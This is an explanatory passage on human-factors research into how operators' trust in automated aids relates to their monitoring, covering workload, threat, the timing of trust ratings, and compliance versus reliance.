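When people who trust an aid more look less, researchers usually infer that trust reduces looking. But looking less can also raise trust, because people who look less discover fewer failures. Suppose an aid stays silent during 6 of 20 malfunctions. A participant who catches all six knows that the aid was right 70 per cent of the time, while one who catches only one, and counts the others as successes, thinks it was right 95 per cent of the time. The participant who looked less now has more reason to trust the aid, even if both began with the same trust. Trust rose in this way among Foroughi and colleagues' participants who overlooked the automation's errors.

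Looking less may instead lower trust under some conditions. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues. Participants did a joystick task while monitoring engine gauges with an aid that was 70 per cent reliable. When the joystick task was harder, they looked at the gauges less and reported lower performance- and process-based trust. Karpinsky and colleagues reasoned that participants with less attention to spare had misjudged what the aid was doing.

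If workload lowers both trust and monitoring, it makes the correlation between them more positive. Low failure expectancy makes the correlation more negative, because it raises trust and reduces monitoring. The two effects can cancel out, so an experiment may find no correlation even though expectancy strongly affects monitoring. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of trust therefore have to compare people with equal workloads as well as equally reliable automation.

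Sato and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people and added a threat. They told half the participants that they would have to redo the experiment if they performed poorly. Each participant did one 20-minute trial with an easy joystick task and one with a hard task, and rated their trust halfway through each. The table shows average scores for performance-based trust.

| | Easy joystick task | Hard joystick task |
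|---|---|---|
| Without the threat | 46.31 | 42.84 |
| With the threat | 45.21 | 48.47 |

Participants trusted the aid less on the harder task when little was at stake, but more when they had something to lose. The aid was equally reliable throughout, so their trust may have reflected more than an estimate of how often it failed. Those who badly needed its help may have come to think better of it.

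The evidence for this is modest. The data were 4.6 times as likely if the threat changed the effect of workload as if it didn't, but the comparison of easy and hard trials was inconclusive within each group. Participants also rated the hard task as barely more demanding than the easy one. And because the experimenters didn't ask participants how often they thought the aid was wrong, they could not tell whether the threat had changed that estimate as well as trust.

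### When people rate their trust

What matters for a miss is the operator's trust in the seconds around the failure. Researchers measure trust before or after then, because stopping the task for a rating would draw attention to the problem. Suppose trust ratings on successive trials correlate at 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further trial. Ratings five trials apart would then correlate at 0.33. If trust at the time of the failure correlates with monitoring at −0.5, a rating from five trials earlier would correlate with monitoring at only −0.16.

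Rating trust after the failure is a more serious problem, because only participants who noticed the failure have a reason to lower their ratings. More trusting participants will therefore seem to miss more failures, even if everyone trusted the automation equally beforehand.

Sato and colleagues' method of asking about trust halfway through a trial is better, and could help show whether trust affects looking or looking affects trust. Researchers could test whether the rating predicts looking in the second half among people who looked equally often in the first. If looking in the first half predicts the rating, but the rating does not predict later looking, then looking is probably shaping trust. However, stopping to answer 13 questions about the aid may make participants more alert to its mistakes.

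A correlation between trust and monitoring is hardest to detect when automation has worked perfectly, which is the situation where first-failure misses happen. If nearly everyone gives the automation the top rating, the ratings can't show who trusts it more. Suppose the correlation is −0.5 among people with a wide range of trust. If a clean record halves the spread of trust, the correlation falls to about −0.28, and researchers would need about 100 participants instead of 29 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

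Experimenters can keep trust ratings below the top of the scale by using unreliable automation, but then they are no longer studying first failures. In the 2019 experiment, the aid gave 14 correct warnings and 6 false alarms in each 20-minute trial, about one error every 200 seconds. It never missed a malfunction, so a participant who ignored the gauges until the warning light came on would have missed nothing. Looking at the gauges less with such an aid is not a sign of poor monitoring, and it can't make participants miss silent failures, as operators do in first-failure experiments.

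Trust ratings can also fail to predict behaviour because people keep up a habit of checking while their trust changes, as the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study seem to have done after an early failure.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers can also test whether trust mediates the effect of an aid's errors on behaviour, meaning that the errors change trust and the change in trust then changes behaviour. If errors change trust by a, and each unit of trust changes behaviour by b among people who experienced the same errors, the effect through trust is a × b. Trust therefore explains none of the effect if either a or b is zero.

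Yamani's slides, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, describe an experiment by Jackson and colleagues. (AAM is advanced air mobility, a planned system of air transport within and between towns.) The aid was either perfect or 70 per cent reliable. The imperfect versions mainly gave false alarms, mainly missed events, or had no main type of error. The experimenters measured trust, compliance with the aid's signals, and reliance on the aid when it gave no signal.

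False alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, and misses reduced reliance more than false alarms did, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Jackson and colleagues present this pattern as a replication of a 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues. Trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

Errors had the same effect on trust in both analyses, so the difference must lie in b. Among participants who had experienced the same errors, trust ratings helped to predict who would follow the aid's signals, but not who would rely on its silence. An operator who misses an unannounced failure is relying on the aid's silence, and trust ratings explained little of that reliance. Accepting wrong advice is compliance, so trust is a more plausible explanation for that kind of error.

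Even for compliance, trust can't explain the whole pattern, because false alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts. Suppose each lowers trust by 2 points, and each point lost reduces compliance by 5 percentage points. Trust then accounts for a fall of 10 percentage points after either error. If compliance falls by 25 percentage points after false alarms and 12 after misses, something else must explain the 13-point difference.

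Separate failure expectancies for false alarms and misses could explain this. They could also explain why Bahner and colleagues' students prepared only for the kind of failure they had experienced.

Expectancy may also explain some of the effect on compliance that trust seems to explain. The experimenters varied the aid's errors but did not vary trust independently of them. A participant who happened to notice more false alarms would both trust the aid less and follow it less, and the lower compliance would look like an effect of trust. The analysis did not find that trust mediated reliance, but it could have missed a small effect.

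In this experiment, trust grew only among participants with the perfect aid, but in Sato and colleagues' 2025 experiment it grew even though the aid was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, and participants may have started with different expectations. An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time can gain the trust of someone who expected a poor one but will disappoint someone who expected a perfect one.

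Yamani describes the error rates of about 30 per cent in these experiments as unrealistically high. At that rate, the chance of using the aid 20 times without it making an error is less than 1 in 1,000. In his slides, he proposes measuring people's workload and readiness to intervene while they monitor highly reliable automation. Trust ratings would have to predict behaviour under those conditions to explain why people miss first failures.
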